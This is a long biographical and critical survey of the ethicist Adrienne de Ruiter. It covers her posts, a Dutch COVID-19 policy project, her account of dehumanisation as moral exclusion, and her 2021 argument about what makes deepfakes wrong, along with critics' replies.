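# Adrienne de Ruiter: career and work on dehumanisation, deepfakes and social AI

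## Education, posts and publications

Adrienne de Ruiter, a Dutch ethicist and political philosopher, is an assistant professor at the University of Humanistic Studies in Utrecht. She is known mostly for a 2021 article on what makes deepfakes wrong and for her work on dehumanisation, the failure to treat, perceive or portray people as human.

Much of her work concerns moral status. A being has moral status if its interests or claims count morally in their own right. Most people think a child has it and a chair does not, since someone who smashes a chair may wrong its owner but not the chair itself. Animals are a harder case, and some philosophers think machines are too. De Ruiter began by studying how people come to treat other human beings as if they had no moral status, even though hardly anyone would deny in theory that they have it.

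### Education

According to the University of Humanistic Studies, which gives no dates, De Ruiter studied Liberal Arts and Sciences and Philosophy at Utrecht University. She also holds three master's degrees: Middle East Studies from Leiden University, Conflict Studies and Human Rights from Utrecht, and Contemporary Philosophy from the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. Her earliest publication listed on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, is *The political character of absolute enmity* (2012). In it, she compares two books by the German jurist Carl Schmitt and argues that his distinction between conventional, real and absolute enmity is hard to apply because somebody must first decide whether the opponent really is an existential threat.

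De Ruiter did her doctorate at the European University Institute in Florence, where she defended her thesis, *Dehumanisation and moral silencing*, on 15 January 2019. Jennifer Welsh supervised it. The examiners were Welsh and Andrea Sangiovanni, both of the institute, Nick Vaughan-Williams of the University of Warwick, and Bert van den Brink of Utrecht University. The thesis's main claim, that dehumanisation wrongs people by taking away their ability to make moral claims on others, is philosophical, though the thesis belongs to the institute's series in political and social sciences.

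The institute kept the full text of the thesis closed until 15 January 2023. Before then, de Ruiter published two articles on the subject, *To be or not to be human* (2021) and *Failing to see what matters most* (2022). She also reworked the thesis into a book, *Dehumanization in the Global Migration Crisis*, which Oxford University Press published in 2024.

### Posts

After her PhD, she taught global justice, human rights and the ethics of war at the University of Newcastle. She then became a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Humanistic Studies, and later an assistant professor there. The university lists these posts in order but without years, so dated documents can only narrow down when she held each one.

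If "after her PhD" means after the defence, the Newcastle post began no earlier than January 2019. It had probably ended by 15 September 2020, when a Dutch project on COVID-19 policy started in Utrecht with de Ruiter on its team, though she may have joined the project late or held both posts at once. She was certainly working in Utrecht by June 2021, because the first page of the deepfake article lists that affiliation.

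The date of her promotion to assistant professor is less certain. The online magazine Psyche, for which she wrote an essay on moral intuitions about deepfakes, describes her in its author note as a postdoctoral researcher and cites the 2021 article, so she was still a postdoc around the middle of that year or later. She had a more senior post by 25 September 2024, when the university published the interview *Adrienne de Ruiter on dehumanisation in the global migration crisis* (2024). The promotion could have happened during the three years in between.

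The English text of the same interview has also caused some confusion about her rank by listing her as "Associate Professor of Humanism and Philosophy", which looks like a translator's mistake. At Dutch universities, a *universitair docent* is equivalent to an assistant professor and a *universitair hoofddocent* to an associate professor. The University of Humanistic Studies lists her as *universitair docent* on its Dutch staff page and as "Assistant professor" on its English profile. Elsewhere, the translated interview uses "lecturer-researcher", which also fits the lower rank.

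### The COVID-19 project

The project in Utrecht ran from 15 September 2020 to 14 September 2022 and examined how the Dutch government had justified its pandemic measures. ZonMw, the Dutch funder of health research, paid for it with a grant of about $223,000. The university's research portal lists both de Ruiter and Pieter Dronkers as principal investigators. But the university's own description of the project, *How can we ensure that our policy remains caring*, lists Dronkers alone as research leader, with Carlo Leget as main applicant and de Ruiter, Alistair Niemeijer and Els van Wijngaarden as researchers. The grant record also lists only Dronkers as in charge, so de Ruiter was probably a member of a team of five that he led.

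The team worked from care ethics, an approach in moral philosophy that starts from people's dependence on one another. In its best-known political version, the American political scientist Joan Tronto regards caring for each other and for the world people share as the basic task of politics. In the grant abstract in Pandemic PACT's *A (care) ethical analysis of COVID-19 policymaking*, the team used this approach to criticise the Dutch response. The researchers accepted that the measures of early 2020 had slowed infections and hospital admissions, but objected that the government had often given no sound ethical argument for far-reaching decisions, or only a one-sided utilitarian one, which weighs total benefit against total harm. They also objected that the people the measures hit hardest had little or no say in them. The ban on visits to the elderly was one of their examples.

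All of this was in the research plan, so the criticism is a position the project started from and developed, not a result.

The policy framework that came out of the project, *Zorgzaam uit de crisis* (roughly, "Caring out of the crisis"), describes the team's method in its notes. Between October 2020 and January 2021, the team analysed more than 30 letters in which the Ministry of Health, Welfare and Sport had explained its policy to parliament between 27 February and 27 September 2020. The researchers first used software to map the morally loaded words in the letters, and from the results they chose three to follow: vulnerability, necessity and responsibility. They then read every letter, looking for passages containing those words, and grouped the passages to see what the ministry meant by each word and how it used the word in its argument.

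Interviews came next. From April to December 2021 the team spoke with 54 people: people in vulnerable positions, their relatives, and those who cared for them. There was also one focus group with six volunteers who help undocumented people, recognised refugees and others who struggle to get medical care. The interviews covered four areas:

- people with a mild intellectual disability (the grant abstract had people with mental illness in residential care in this place);
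- older people living at home with long-term care or support;
- the relatives of people who had died in a hospice during the crisis;
- undocumented people and recognised refugees.

The last of these was close to de Ruiter's doctoral subject, and the University of Humanistic Studies (2022) published a separate report on it in January 2022. The team held 54 interviews to understand how people had experienced the measures. That number is enough for this purpose, but not for estimating how common a given experience was. The researchers checked their interpretation of the interviews against other studies and in round-table discussions with people involved in policy.

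De Ruiter's main academic publication on the pandemic is *Balancing words, balancing lives* (2023), which she wrote with Dekking, Leget and Dronkers. Its subject is the word "vulnerable" in Dutch political discourse. In a letter of 12 March 2020, the ministry urged people to limit visits to vulnerable persons, explaining that this meant the elderly and people with reduced resistance. That definition excludes a healthy forty-year-old with insecure work and an overcrowded flat. De Ruiter and her colleagues argue that such language presents vulnerability as a fixed, natural condition of age and illness, and draws attention away from income, class, cultural background and living conditions. It also draws attention away from the authorities' own part in creating vulnerability, worsening it or failing to relieve it. The researchers call this "de-responsibilisation".

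The scope of the argument depends on what "rhetorical strategy", the authors' phrase for the practice, means. A close reading of political language can show what the wording leaves out. Whether ministers chose the wording in order to leave it out is a separate question, and in the first weeks of a new disease there was an obvious medical reason to single out the old and the ill. The authors write cautiously that the practice "can be understood as" de-responsibilisation.

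### The route into technology

De Ruiter moved into the ethics of technology earlier than one might assume from her list of publications. The journal *Philosophy & Technology* received the manuscript of *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021) on 14 September 2020, one day before the COVID-19 project officially began. It accepted the article on 21 May 2021 and put it online on 10 June, almost three years before her book on dehumanisation came out.

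A deepfake is realistic video or audio, made with machine learning, of a person doing or saying what they did not necessarily do or say. The software learns from many examples what a face or voice is like, without a programmer describing it. De Ruiter distinguishes two common techniques for video. In a face swap, the software puts one person's features on somebody else's face in an existing recording. In facial re-enactment, a second person's expressions control the target's face, so that a politician seems to speak an actor's words. The methods she described in 2021 train two networks against each other. One produces footage and the other learns to distinguish it from real footage, and the fakes improve as training continues. Cruder edits made with ordinary tools have other names, such as "cheap fakes". The definition of a deepfake does not depend on its purpose, so it covers both a pornographic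 face swap and a malaria campaign's video of David Beckham appearing to speak nine languages.

The documents only partly explain why de Ruiter, a scholar of refugees and dehumanisation, took up deepfakes. In her acknowledgements she thanks Philip Brey, a philosopher of technology, for comments and for supporting her "exploration of the issue of deepfake technology and its ethical dimensions". This suggests she was entering a new field with help from someone already in it, but she does not say there what first drew her to it.

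She gave a fuller account in the 2024 interview with the University of Humanistic Studies, four years after submitting the article. She said her current research continues her enquiry into human moral status and the challenges to it, now within the philosophy and ethics of technology. In her work on dehumanisation, she asks how people can fail to see and treat each other as human beings. In her newer work, she asks how technologies such as social AI, systems built to interact with people as a social partner would, affect our idea of what makes us human, and what moral status we can ascribe to ourselves in light of them.

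This is a good description of her research on social AI, the example she gives, but less obviously of how she came to deepfakes. The 2021 article cites none of her own earlier work and no title on dehumanisation. Its sources are mostly about deepfakes, disinformation, face transplants and the law of publicity. She may have seen the continuity, or at least put it into words, only later. Or she may have had it in mind from the start and seen no need to mention it in an article for readers in another field.

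De Ruiter continued to work on dehumanisation when she took up deepfakes. *To be or not to be human* came out in March 2021, three months before the deepfake article, and *Failing to see what matters most* followed in August 2022. On 23 May 2025 she was listed as a speaker at Utrecht University's *Workshop on Degradation and Dehumanization*. Later that year her interest in who counts morally extended beyond humans. In *Where to aim with multispecies climate justice*, van Vugt, de Ruiter and Henning argue that blending nature and society into one has held back theories of climate justice for humans and other species. They propose critical realism, a philosophy on which the world has a structure independent of our ideas about it, as a better foundation.

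### Present role and main publications

De Ruiter is now assistant professor of humanism and philosophy at the University of Humanistic Studies in Utrecht. PhilPeople lists the post as part-time. The university's Dutch profile of her, which includes publications up to October 2026, describes her teaching area as ethics and technology. The older English profile describes it more broadly as ethics, philosophy and the meaning of humanity. Both descriptions fit Future Challenges to Humanity and Humanism, a master's course she singled out in 2024. Its students consider how artificial intelligence, genetic engineering and the climate crisis challenge familiar ideas about humanity and about humanism as an outlook.

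Her latest research concerns people's relationships with ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika. Her two recent articles on AI are *Dangerous liaisons* (2025) and *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters* (2026). She also writes for the general public, as in the Psyche essay and a Dutch book chapter from October 2025 on how deepfakes affect people's trust in each other.

The table gives the year each work first appeared. Some bibliographies date the two dehumanisation articles to 2023, the year of the printed journal volumes.

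| Year | Work | Type and publisher | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | *The political character of absolute enmity* | Article, *Archiv für Rechts- und Sozialphilosophie* | Carl Schmitt on enemies |
| 2019 | *Dehumanisation and moral silencing* | Doctoral thesis, European University Institute | Dehumanisation |
| 2021 | *To be or not to be human* | Article, *European Journal of Political Theory* | Dehumanisation |
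| 2021 | *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* | Article, *Philosophy & Technology* | Deepfakes |
| 2022 | *Failing to see what matters most* | Article, *Contemporary Political Theory* | Dehumanisation |
| 2023 | *Balancing words, balancing lives* | Co-authored article, *International Journal of Care and Caring* | Vulnerability in COVID-19 policy |
| 2024 | *Dehumanization in the Global Migration Crisis* | Book, Oxford University Press | Dehumanisation |
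| 2025 | *Dangerous liaisons* | Article, *AI and Society* | Social AI and moral status |
| 2025 | *Where to aim with multispecies climate justice* | Co-authored article, *Environmental Politics* | Climate justice beyond humans |
| 2026 | *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters* | Article, *Philosophy & Technology* | Feelings towards AI companions |

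## What dehumanisation is: the thesis, the articles and the 2024 book

### The dignity view

Scholars and journalists apply the word "dehumanising" to very different things, from a squalid refugee camp to a politician calling people vermin. It isn't obvious what they all mean by it, since the victims are still human and hardly anyone doubts that they are biologically human. De Ruiter therefore starts her thesis by asking what it means to dehumanise someone.

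According to de Ruiter, the predominant view in moral philosophy is that dehumanisation severely violates or degrades human dignity. On this view, every human being has a worth that others must respect, and slavery or torture is dehumanising because it attacks that worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dehumanization* (2025) traces this idea to Renaissance and Enlightenment humanists, some of whom emphasised dignity, while others derived natural rights from capacities they took to be distinctively human, such as reason and autonomy.

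De Ruiter has two objections. One is that the dignity view depends on contentious claims about what it means to be human. If dignity rests on reason, for example, it is unclear why a newborn has dignity. Some philosophers of biology also deny that any capacity is both unique to humans and common to all of them. A defender can reply, as the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum does, that our values, not biology, determine which capacities are essential, but people disagree about values too.

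Her other objection is that the dignity view does not clearly separate seeing people as *less human* from seeing them as *less than human*. An official might think refugees are simple people who don't mind sleeping ten to a room, while a guard might see a detainee's thirst as no reason to fetch water. Both offend against dignity, so on the dignity view they seem to differ only in degree, but de Ruiter thinks they differ in kind.

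She counts only the guard's attitude as dehumanisation. She calls the official's attitude infra-humanisation, which means regarding people as human but of lower rank. The term comes from social psychology, where Jacques-Philippe Leyens and colleagues used it for seeing others as less capable of emotions that people consider uniquely human, such as guilt and nostalgia. De Ruiter uses it more broadly, and holds that someone can marginalise, stigmatise or criminalise people while still regarding them as human.

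### Moral silencing

The thesis's alternative to the dignity view starts from the moral claims people make on each other every day. When people say "you promised" or "stop, that hurts", they expect the other person to comply or give a reason for refusing. De Ruiter argues that human beings share a "discursive moral community" in which they can appeal to each other like this. People don't relate to animals or objects this way. A dog can whine for food, and its owner may well have a duty to feed it, but the dog cannot argue that it should be fed.

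Relating to someone as a fellow human being then means recognising them as a person who can make such claims, and dehumanising them means failing to recognise this. The victim can still speak, but nothing they say has any force as a claim on the perpetrator. De Ruiter calls this loss moral silencing and argues that it is what makes dehumanisation wrong.

Silencing in this sense is different from refusing a request. An official who listens to an asylum seeker's reasons and then unjustly rejects the application has wronged the applicant but not silenced them. Silencing also happens within a particular relationship, so a doctor may still listen to a detainee whose pleas mean nothing to the guards.

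De Ruiter considers moral silencing a unique wrong because morality depends on people being able to make claims on one another. Moral silencing takes away a person's means of asserting any claim, including a protest against the silencing, whereas theft violates a claim that the owner can still assert.

The account does not easily cover people who cannot make moral claims. The Nazis killed disabled children in their "euthanasia" campaign, which few would hesitate to call dehumanising. But an infant cannot make moral claims, so a perpetrator cannot take that ability away. Appealing to the claims that parents and others make on the child's behalf does not solve the problem, because the parents would then be the ones who lose their voice, and the main victim is surely the child.

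### The paradox of dehumanisation

The view that perpetrators stop seeing their victims as human faces a more general problem, which philosophers call the paradox of dehumanisation. Perpetrators seem to deny their victims' humanity and acknowledge it at the same time. De Ruiter gives three examples in *To be or not to be human*. Nazi propaganda likened Jews to rats but also called them "poisoners of culture", though a rat cannot corrupt a culture. Stalin's regime called its opponents vermin but gave them show trials, though nobody puts vermin on trial. During the Rwandan genocide, Hutu perpetrators called the Tutsi cockroaches and raped Tutsi women.

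Some scholars conclude that dehumanisation explains much less than people think. Kronfeldner (2024), in *The Mirage of a 'Paradox' of Dehumanization*, traces this scepticism back at least to Leo Kuper's 1989 discussion of the Aché people of Paraguay. Their persecutors called the Aché "rabid rats" but sold Aché girls into prostitution. Kuper found this inconsistent and warned against concluding too readily that dehumanisation had taken place. Later sceptics went further. Johannes Lang argued that concentration camp guards recognised that their prisoners had thoughts and feelings, because the guards wanted power over those thoughts and feelings. Kate Manne pointed out that only a human being can sensibly be an enemy, a rival or a traitor. On this view, people who call others vermin are mostly insulting people they know to be human.

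Others keep the concept and explain the tension differently. David Livingstone Smith thinks dehumanisers really do hold contradictory beliefs. In *Real Dehumanization* (2025), he explains that they see a human being in front of them but also defer to supposed experts who tell them the creature is subhuman. They therefore regard the victim as both wholly human and wholly subhuman, and so as a kind of monster. Smith compares the effect to a werewolf, which is horrifying in a way that a wolf is not. Johannes Steizinger found two separate concepts of the human in Nazi ideology, one biological and the other concerning a metaphysical "race-soul" that Jews supposedly lacked.

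De Ruiter's simpler solution is that perpetrators deny their victims' human standing only in a moral sense. They may know that the victim belongs to the species and has a human subjectivity, meaning human thoughts and feelings, but they deny that this subjectivity counts against mistreating the person. This is no more contradictory than an angler believing that fish feel pain and not caring. De Ruiter illustrates the idea with examples from the memoirs of Primo Levi, the Italian writer who survived Auschwitz.

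De Ruiter can therefore accept most of what the sceptics observed. The guards Lang describes recognised that their prisoners had minds, but on her account people can dehumanise others without denying that they have minds.

This solution limits what De Ruiter can use dehumanisation to explain. Many psychologists want to say that people stop caring what happens to others because they have come to see them as less than human. De Ruiter cannot say this because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, on her view seeing someone as having no moral standing *is* dehumanising them, and a thing cannot cause itself. Explaining why ordinary people joined in a genocide therefore still requires something else, such as propaganda, fear or orders.

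In a footnote, Kronfeldner makes the related complaint that de Ruiter's account is too "monistic". Kronfeldner distinguishes three senses of being human: belonging to a group, having its typical properties, and having moral standing. People can deny any of these, wholly or in part, in what they do, say or think, and Kronfeldner argues that one such denial can be enough for dehumanisation. De Ruiter gives philosophical weight only to moral standing, which she bases on subjectivity alone. But Kronfeldner allows that moral standing can take priority when the question is why some conduct is wrong rather than why it happened. Since de Ruiter mostly asks why conduct is wrong, leaving aside the perpetrator's reasons does little to weaken her account on that question.

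### What changed after the thesis

In the thesis, dehumanisers fail to recognise that a person can make moral claims. In *Failing to see what matters most*, they fail to recognise that a person's human subjectivity is a moral reason not to mistreat them. De Ruiter (2024) keeps this second idea in *Dehumanization in the Global Migration Crisis*, where she describes dehumanisation as a form of moral exclusion marked by "blindness to the significance of their human subjectivity".

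In her interview with the University of Humanistic Studies, de Ruiter says she kept sharpening her argument after the defence. This understates the change, because the centre of the theory moved from what victims can say to what they experience. For adults who can speak, the two versions usually lead to the same verdict: if my pain gives you no reason to stop, my saying "stop, that hurts" gives you none either. But the later version also covers infants, who have experiences but cannot make claims, and this is a clear improvement.

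She also presents the later version as a way to connect rival theories. It keeps the idea that dehumanisers deny someone's humanity, treats dehumanisation as moral exclusion, and explains the harm to basic interests, needs and rights.

### The interviews and other evidence

De Ruiter interviewed refugees and asylum seekers in Lebanon, Germany and Italy about the kinds of exclusion they had experienced. She also drew on testimonies published by others. Neither the thesis abstract nor the publisher's description of the book gives the number of interviews or explains how she chose the interviewees.

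In the thesis, de Ruiter used the interviews to support the claim that dehumanisation differs from other kinds of exclusion, such as humiliation and stigmatisation, and to clarify how it relates to rights violations and the deprivation of basic needs. A few detailed accounts can show that a distinction makes sense of real experiences, but even a large number of interviews could not show how common dehumanisation is unless she sampled people for that purpose.

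A bigger difficulty is that the definition concerns the perpetrator's attitude, while the interviews are with victims. A detainee can report what a guard said and did, but has to infer whether the guard gave the detainee's suffering any moral weight. Victims are good witnesses to whether anyone responded to their pleas, so their testimony bears more directly on the thesis's idea of moral silencing than on the later definition.

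The book also analyses how reporting on migration uses the word "dehumanisation". De Ruiter notes that people apply it both to confinement in undignified camps and to the use of migrants as bargaining chips between governments. On her definition, neither is automatically dehumanising. A government may keep migrants in a terrible camp out of negligence, or because it puts its own citizens' interests far above theirs, and still give the migrants' suffering some weight.

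Robert Spadidakis (2025), who reviewed the book for *Ethics & International Affairs*, reports de Ruiter's conclusion that dehumanisation is less common than people generally assume, but much worse. The claim that it is less common follows largely from her narrow definition, and she could not have discovered it by counting cases in the interviews.

### Animalisation and objectification

De Ruiter gives animalisation, objectification and brutalisation a chapter each, then returns to dehumanisation in the last chapter. In the chapter on animalisation, she discusses testimonies from a migrant detention centre in Libya, where guards called detainees dogs and donkeys while abusing them. She treats the comparison as a metaphor that marks the detainees as having a subhuman moral status, and doesn't think that such guards usually mistake people for animals. Not every animal comparison is dehumanising.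 Calling someone a chicken, for example, accuses them of cowardice without denying that they are human.

Most people think a dog's pain counts for something, which complicates the definition. Suppose a guard feeds detainees properly and avoids hurting them, as a decent farmer would with cattle, but sees nothing wrong in penning them up, separating families and ignoring everything they say. Spadidakis summarises the book's definition as exclusion in which a person's experiences and feelings get *no* moral consideration. This guard gives them some, so on that wording the guard is not dehumanising anyone, which seems wrong. De Ruiter could answer that the guard ignores what is specifically human in the detainees' experience, such as their humiliation and their hopes for their children. But then she needs to say which experiences are specifically human, and that brings back some of the dispute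 she wanted to avoid when she rejected the dignity view.

Objectification works differently because objects have no experiences. According to Spadidakis, de Ruiter pays particular attention to people who describe migrants as garbage or waste, language that evokes disgust and makes it easier to disengage morally. She argues that objectification tends to produce indifference, whereas other forms of dehumanisation may involve hatred. As with animalisation, she does not think that objectification is always dehumanising. A government that uses migrants as bargaining chips treats them as tools, but it dehumanises them only if their suffering would never count as a reason to stop.

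De Ruiter thinks this kind of indifference is less common than dehumanisation that engages with victims' minds. Her clearest example is torture. Torturers rely on the victim's capacity to suffer and feel humiliated, so they can hardly be unaware of it, but they give it no moral significance. She even calls torture *de facto* dehumanising, which is harder to defend. An interrogator might believe that the prisoner's agony counts heavily against torture but that the need for information outweighs it. That interrogator may be doing something terrible, but does not fit the definition.

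### Resentment and the sharp line

Spadidakis's review appears to be the book's only scholarly review so far, and de Ruiter does not seem to have replied to it in print. He accepts her main thesis but thinks she has not fully dealt with the paradox. De Ruiter observes that dehumanisers are often intensely angry with their victims. Philosophers such as P. F. Strawson understand resentment as a response to a moral injury, and people who commit genocide often believe that they are the injured party. If so, they must think their victims can wrong them. Spadidakis concludes that they implicitly recognise the victims as accountable members of their moral community, even while explicitly denying it.

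De Ruiter knew the philosophical background, since she cites Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* in *Failing to see what matters most*. Her distinction also offers a reply, because being answerable for what one does is different from being owed decent treatment. A Stalinist prosecutor could hold the defendants fully responsible for their supposed crimes and still give their suffering no weight. The show trial also fits the older idea of moral silencing rather well, because the court demands a confession and nothing the accused say in their own defence can change the verdict.

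Resentment does not refute her definition, but it limits what she can claim. If perpetrators still hold their victims responsible, they have not excluded them from the moral community entirely, because they still expect the victims to meet moral duties even while denying them moral protection.

Experiments on a similar question give no clear answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes studies from 2017 in which Rai, Valdesolo and Graham found that dehumanising attitudes increased support for violence as a means to another goal, but not for violence driven by moral judgement of the victims. This seems to fit Spadidakis's view, since people who want to punish need someone who can deserve punishment. But the researchers measured dehumanisation as the denial of mental capacities, which de Ruiter says dehumanisers need not deny. Studies with other measures have linked dehumanisation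 to both kinds of violence.

Spadidakis also doubts that anyone can reliably tell dehumanisation from infra-humanisation. De Ruiter thinks it is possible by looking closely at perpetrators' words, actions and attitudes. Spadidakis instead suggests a spectrum on which wrongs are worse the less moral status the perpetrator sees in the victim.

A line can exist even if it is hard to find. A better argument for the spectrum is that moral weight seems to come in degrees. Someone who gives a migrant's suffering a hundredth of the normal weight will behave almost exactly like someone who gives it none, yet on de Ruiter's definition only the second dehumanises. She cannot easily give up the line, because one of her two objections to the dignity view was that it blurred this distinction.

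De Ruiter's thesis supports a threshold for dehumanisation better than the book's definition does. A court that hears a weak case and dismisses it differs from one that refuses to let the person in, even if the person gets nothing either way. If dehumanisation means losing the standing to make claims at all, there is a real threshold, even if concern varies by degree on one side of it.

Spadidakis's remaining worry is practical. De Ruiter would usually count labels such as "criminal" as infra-humanisation, and he fears that this milder-sounding term will make serious injustices look less serious. It need not do so if nobody reads the category as a measure of harm. An infra-humanising policy that ranks migrants' lives far below citizens' and leaves thousands of people to drown is worse than one guard's dehumanising treatment of one detainee.

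## What makes a deepfake wrong: the 2021 article and its critics

### Morally suspect, but not wrong in itself

Many people feel uneasy about realistic videos of someone doing something they never did. In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, de Ruiter asks whether this unease points to a real moral wrong. Most earlier writers had discussed consequences, such as blackmail, rigged elections and incitement to violence. She asks whether the technology or the videos break a moral norm regardless of their consequences, so she starts from deontology, the family of theories that judge acts by moral rules or duties and not only by results.

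Deepfakes don't have to deceive anyone, although deception is the obvious candidate for what makes them wrong. As the philosopher Gilbert Ryle pointed out, "deceive" is a success verb, which means nobody has deceived anyone until somebody believes something false. De Ruiter mentions a man who used deepfake technology to put his wife on a late-night talk show, and the wife knew she had never been on it. Companies are also developing software to restore the voices of people who can no longer speak because of illness, and their families will know the voice is artificial.

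A deepfake might still be wrong because it makes people doubt genuine recordings. Someone caught on tape can then claim that the tape is fake, which the legal scholars Citron and Chesney call the "liar's dividend". De Ruiter thinks such doubt could do grave damage and that labels would only partly help, since they also remind viewers how good an unlabelled fake could be. But she considers it a side effect that doesn't make deepfakes inherently wrong, just as the risk of theft by hackers doesn't make online banking inherently wrong. Her Dutch chapter for general readers, *Deepfakes en vertrouwen* (2025), is about people's trust in each other, a wider question than trust in recordings.

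De Ruiter accepts that a tool isn't inherently wrong just because it can do great harm. But she thinks deepfake technology differs from a chainsaw, to which a defender might compare it. Its main purpose is to produce footage that isn't genuine, and its benign uses are secondary, whereas people who do harm with a chainsaw are misusing a tool whose main purpose is innocent.

De Ruiter recognises that film studios and game designers also make convincing footage of things that never happened, so this alone doesn't set deepfakes apart. But a film actor actually performs in front of the camera, and a game character usually doesn't depict a real person, whereas a deepfake uses the face or voice of a real person who may not have agreed. De Ruiter says the technology is most relevant when people are unable or unwilling to appear in a recording. It can help those who are unable, such as patients who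 have lost their voice, but it also lets others override the refusal of those who are unwilling. Because almost anyone can do this with a few photographs or a little audio, she calls the technology "morally suspect", though not inherently wrong.

Calling deepfakes "suspect" is therefore partly a judgement about how people use the technology, and that use could change. She cites a 2019 count by the security company Deeptrace, which found that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic. If most users were patients restoring their voices, the same software would deserve less suspicion. Her technical account dates from 2021, but her moral argument doesn't depend on how the software works. She presented the more permissive half of her conclusion to general readers in the Psyche essay *Why we should rethink our moral intuitions about deepfakes*. According to its summary line, deepfakes aren't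 necessarily unethical just because they unsettle our ideas of deception and authenticity.

### The three factors

If the technology is not wrong in itself, people have to judge each deepfake separately. For De Ruiter, an acceptable deepfake meets three conditions. The person shown has consented, or there is at least no reason to expect them to disapprove. The maker says openly that it is fake if viewers might otherwise believe it, and has no malicious aim.

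De Ruiter leaves out what she calls "avatar deepfakes", such as those in the documentary *Welcome to Chechnya*, in which LGBT people who had suffered persecution gave their own testimony behind computer-generated faces. She is interested in deepfakes that combine real faces and voices with invented words or actions.

Non-consensual deepfake pornography is wrong because the person shown would object. A caption saying "this is fake" would remove the deception, but the video would still be wrong for that reason. De Ruiter describes such videos as "virtual coercion" because the maker decides what another person appears to do.

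David Beckham's malaria video passes on all three factors. He supported the campaign, and its aim was to fight malaria. The makers used other people's voices for languages such as Yoruba and Mandarin, so viewers could easily tell he was not speaking them.

Salvador Dalí is a harder case. At the Dalí museum in Florida, an artificial Dalí greets visitors and offers to take a selfie with them. Presumably no visitor thinks he is alive, but nobody can ask him whether he objects. De Ruiter generally suggests asking the next of kin, because they were close to the dead person and can best judge what that person would have wanted. But Dalí had no surviving relatives, and the Dalí Foundation in Spain gave permission instead. A foundation may know an artist's work well, but it lacks the family closeness that her argument relies on. The actor Robin Williams made his wishes clearer in his will, which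 banned commercial use of his image and voice for 25 years after his death.

De Ruiter imagines a case in which an extremist politician's campaign team secretly orders a fake recording of the politician making inflammatory remarks about a minority. The politician consents, and the recording is obviously fake, so the politician can easily disown it. The team hopes it will raise ethnic tensions and win votes. There is still some deception, because the public doesn't know who ordered the recording, but de Ruiter argues that consent and a clear label don't make it acceptable. It wrongs the minority, as would a leaflet with the same purpose. Intent therefore affects whether a deepfake is wrong, but it doesn't explain what is special about deepfakes.

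More than one factor can count against the same deepfake. In 2022, a deepfake showed the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, urging Ukrainians to surrender. If nobody had believed it, it would have deceived nobody on de Ruiter's definition, but she could still condemn it because Zelensky would object to it and its maker meant harm. Flattery and Miller (2024), in *Deepfakes and Dishonesty*, would still call the maker dishonest, because they define dishonesty as intentionally distorting the facts where people expect facts. They conclude that many well-meant deepfakes are also dishonest in some respect. This doesn't refute de Ruiter's view that such deepfakes can be acceptable, since Flattery and Miller think a dishonest act can be morally permissible.

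### Why the face matters

De Ruiter bases what she calls the distinct wrong of deepfakes solely on the objection of the person shown. She still has to explain how this wrong differs from older ones such as libel.

De Ruiter accepts that deepfake pornography can damage its target's reputation, but says that such a video would wrong the target "even if nobody other than the target were to see it".

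De Ruiter thinks "persona plagiarism", a term from Diakopoulos and Johnson's work on deepfakes in elections, describes deepfakes better than Citron and Chesney's "digital impersonation". The maker of a deepfake passes off their own work as someone else's words or actions, which is the reverse of ordinary plagiarism. A fraudster who copies an executive's voice to order a bank transfer is impersonating the executive, but a student who makes a pornographic video of a classmate isn't pretending to be her. The student wants to control what she appears to do.

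De Ruiter adopts the idea as "digital persona plagiarism", to stress that the maker manipulates data representing a person, not the person's body. But a deepfake can fit this description without being wrong. The Beckham video attributes speech to him that he never produced, yet it does him no wrong. For de Ruiter, the attribution becomes wrong when the person would object to it.

She uses Kant to explain why the objection matters. Kant held that people have a will of their own and that we must never treat them merely as a means to our ends. The student in the example treats his classmate as material for his purposes and disregards her will.

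De Ruiter thinks this explanation is correct but incomplete. On her reading, Kant identifies a person with the mind, especially the will. His theory can explain why it was wrong for the student to ignore what the classmate wanted, but not why using her *face* is so serious.

De Ruiter draws on Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a French philosopher of lived experience, who held that people *are* bodies rather than *have* them. People experience the world through their bodies, and others know them through their bodies too. She supports this with the literature on face transplants, in which the Royal College of Surgeons of England called the face central to our understanding of our own identity. She includes the voice because people also express themselves and recognise each other by it. A deepfake made against someone's will therefore interferes with how their identity forms among other people and goes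 against their own sense of who they are.

Her evidence for the second effect comes from a journalist's 2019 interviews with women who had found themselves in deepfake pornography. Kate wanted to say "That's not me!" and found a moving face much more believable than an edited photograph. Amy worried that people might think it really was her. Tina said it felt "really weird and gross to see my face where it shouldn't be". Kate's and Amy's worries are largely about what others will believe, so damage to reputation explains them well. Tina's reaction is better evidence for de Ruiter, because it would make sense even if Tina knew nobody would be fooled.

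De Ruiter concludes that people have a right to digital self-representation. Under this right, others may not manipulate data representing someone's face or voice to make hyper-realistic footage that shows them in ways they would object to. It does not give people full control over how others represent them online, so it wouldn't forbid an unflattering cartoon or a hostile profile. It is a moral right, and she leaves legal rights to legal scholars. She says she has only outlined the right, and others still need to work out the ethics of ordering, sharing and watching deepfakes as well as making them.

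### A fake that nobody else sees

Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, tests theories like this one with a thought experiment from Carl Öhman. A man makes a pornographic deepfake from pictures a woman has posted of herself online. The technology guarantees that she will never find out and that nobody else will ever see or know about it. The question is whether he has wronged her.

The right de Ruiter proposes forbids making certain footage and doesn't mention an audience, which suggests that a man wrongs a woman if he makes a pornographic deepfake of her and shows it to nobody. De Ruiter's use of Kant points the same way, because the man disregards the woman's will whether or not she learns of the video. Her use of Merleau-Ponty gives less support, since a video that only its maker sees can hardly affect how the woman's identity forms among other people, and she never has the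 shock of seeing it. De Ruiter's remark about how people would not want to appear, "or at least not in footage shared with others", doesn't exempt the secret video, because it concerns what people object to, and most people would surely object to secret pornography of themselves as well. Her theory can therefore condemn the secret video, but mostly through Kant, whom she thought unable to explain what is distinctive about deepfakes.

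Kirkpatrick, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the man has wronged the woman and that existing theories can't explain why. He compares the case to a trespasser who crosses your land without damaging anything but still wrongs you, because it is up to you who may enter. Similarly, Kirkpatrick argues, people have an interest in having authority over who does what with their image, and in being the only source of the actions that appear under their identity. A deepfake made without permission violates that authority, and any harm it then causes is a further wrong.

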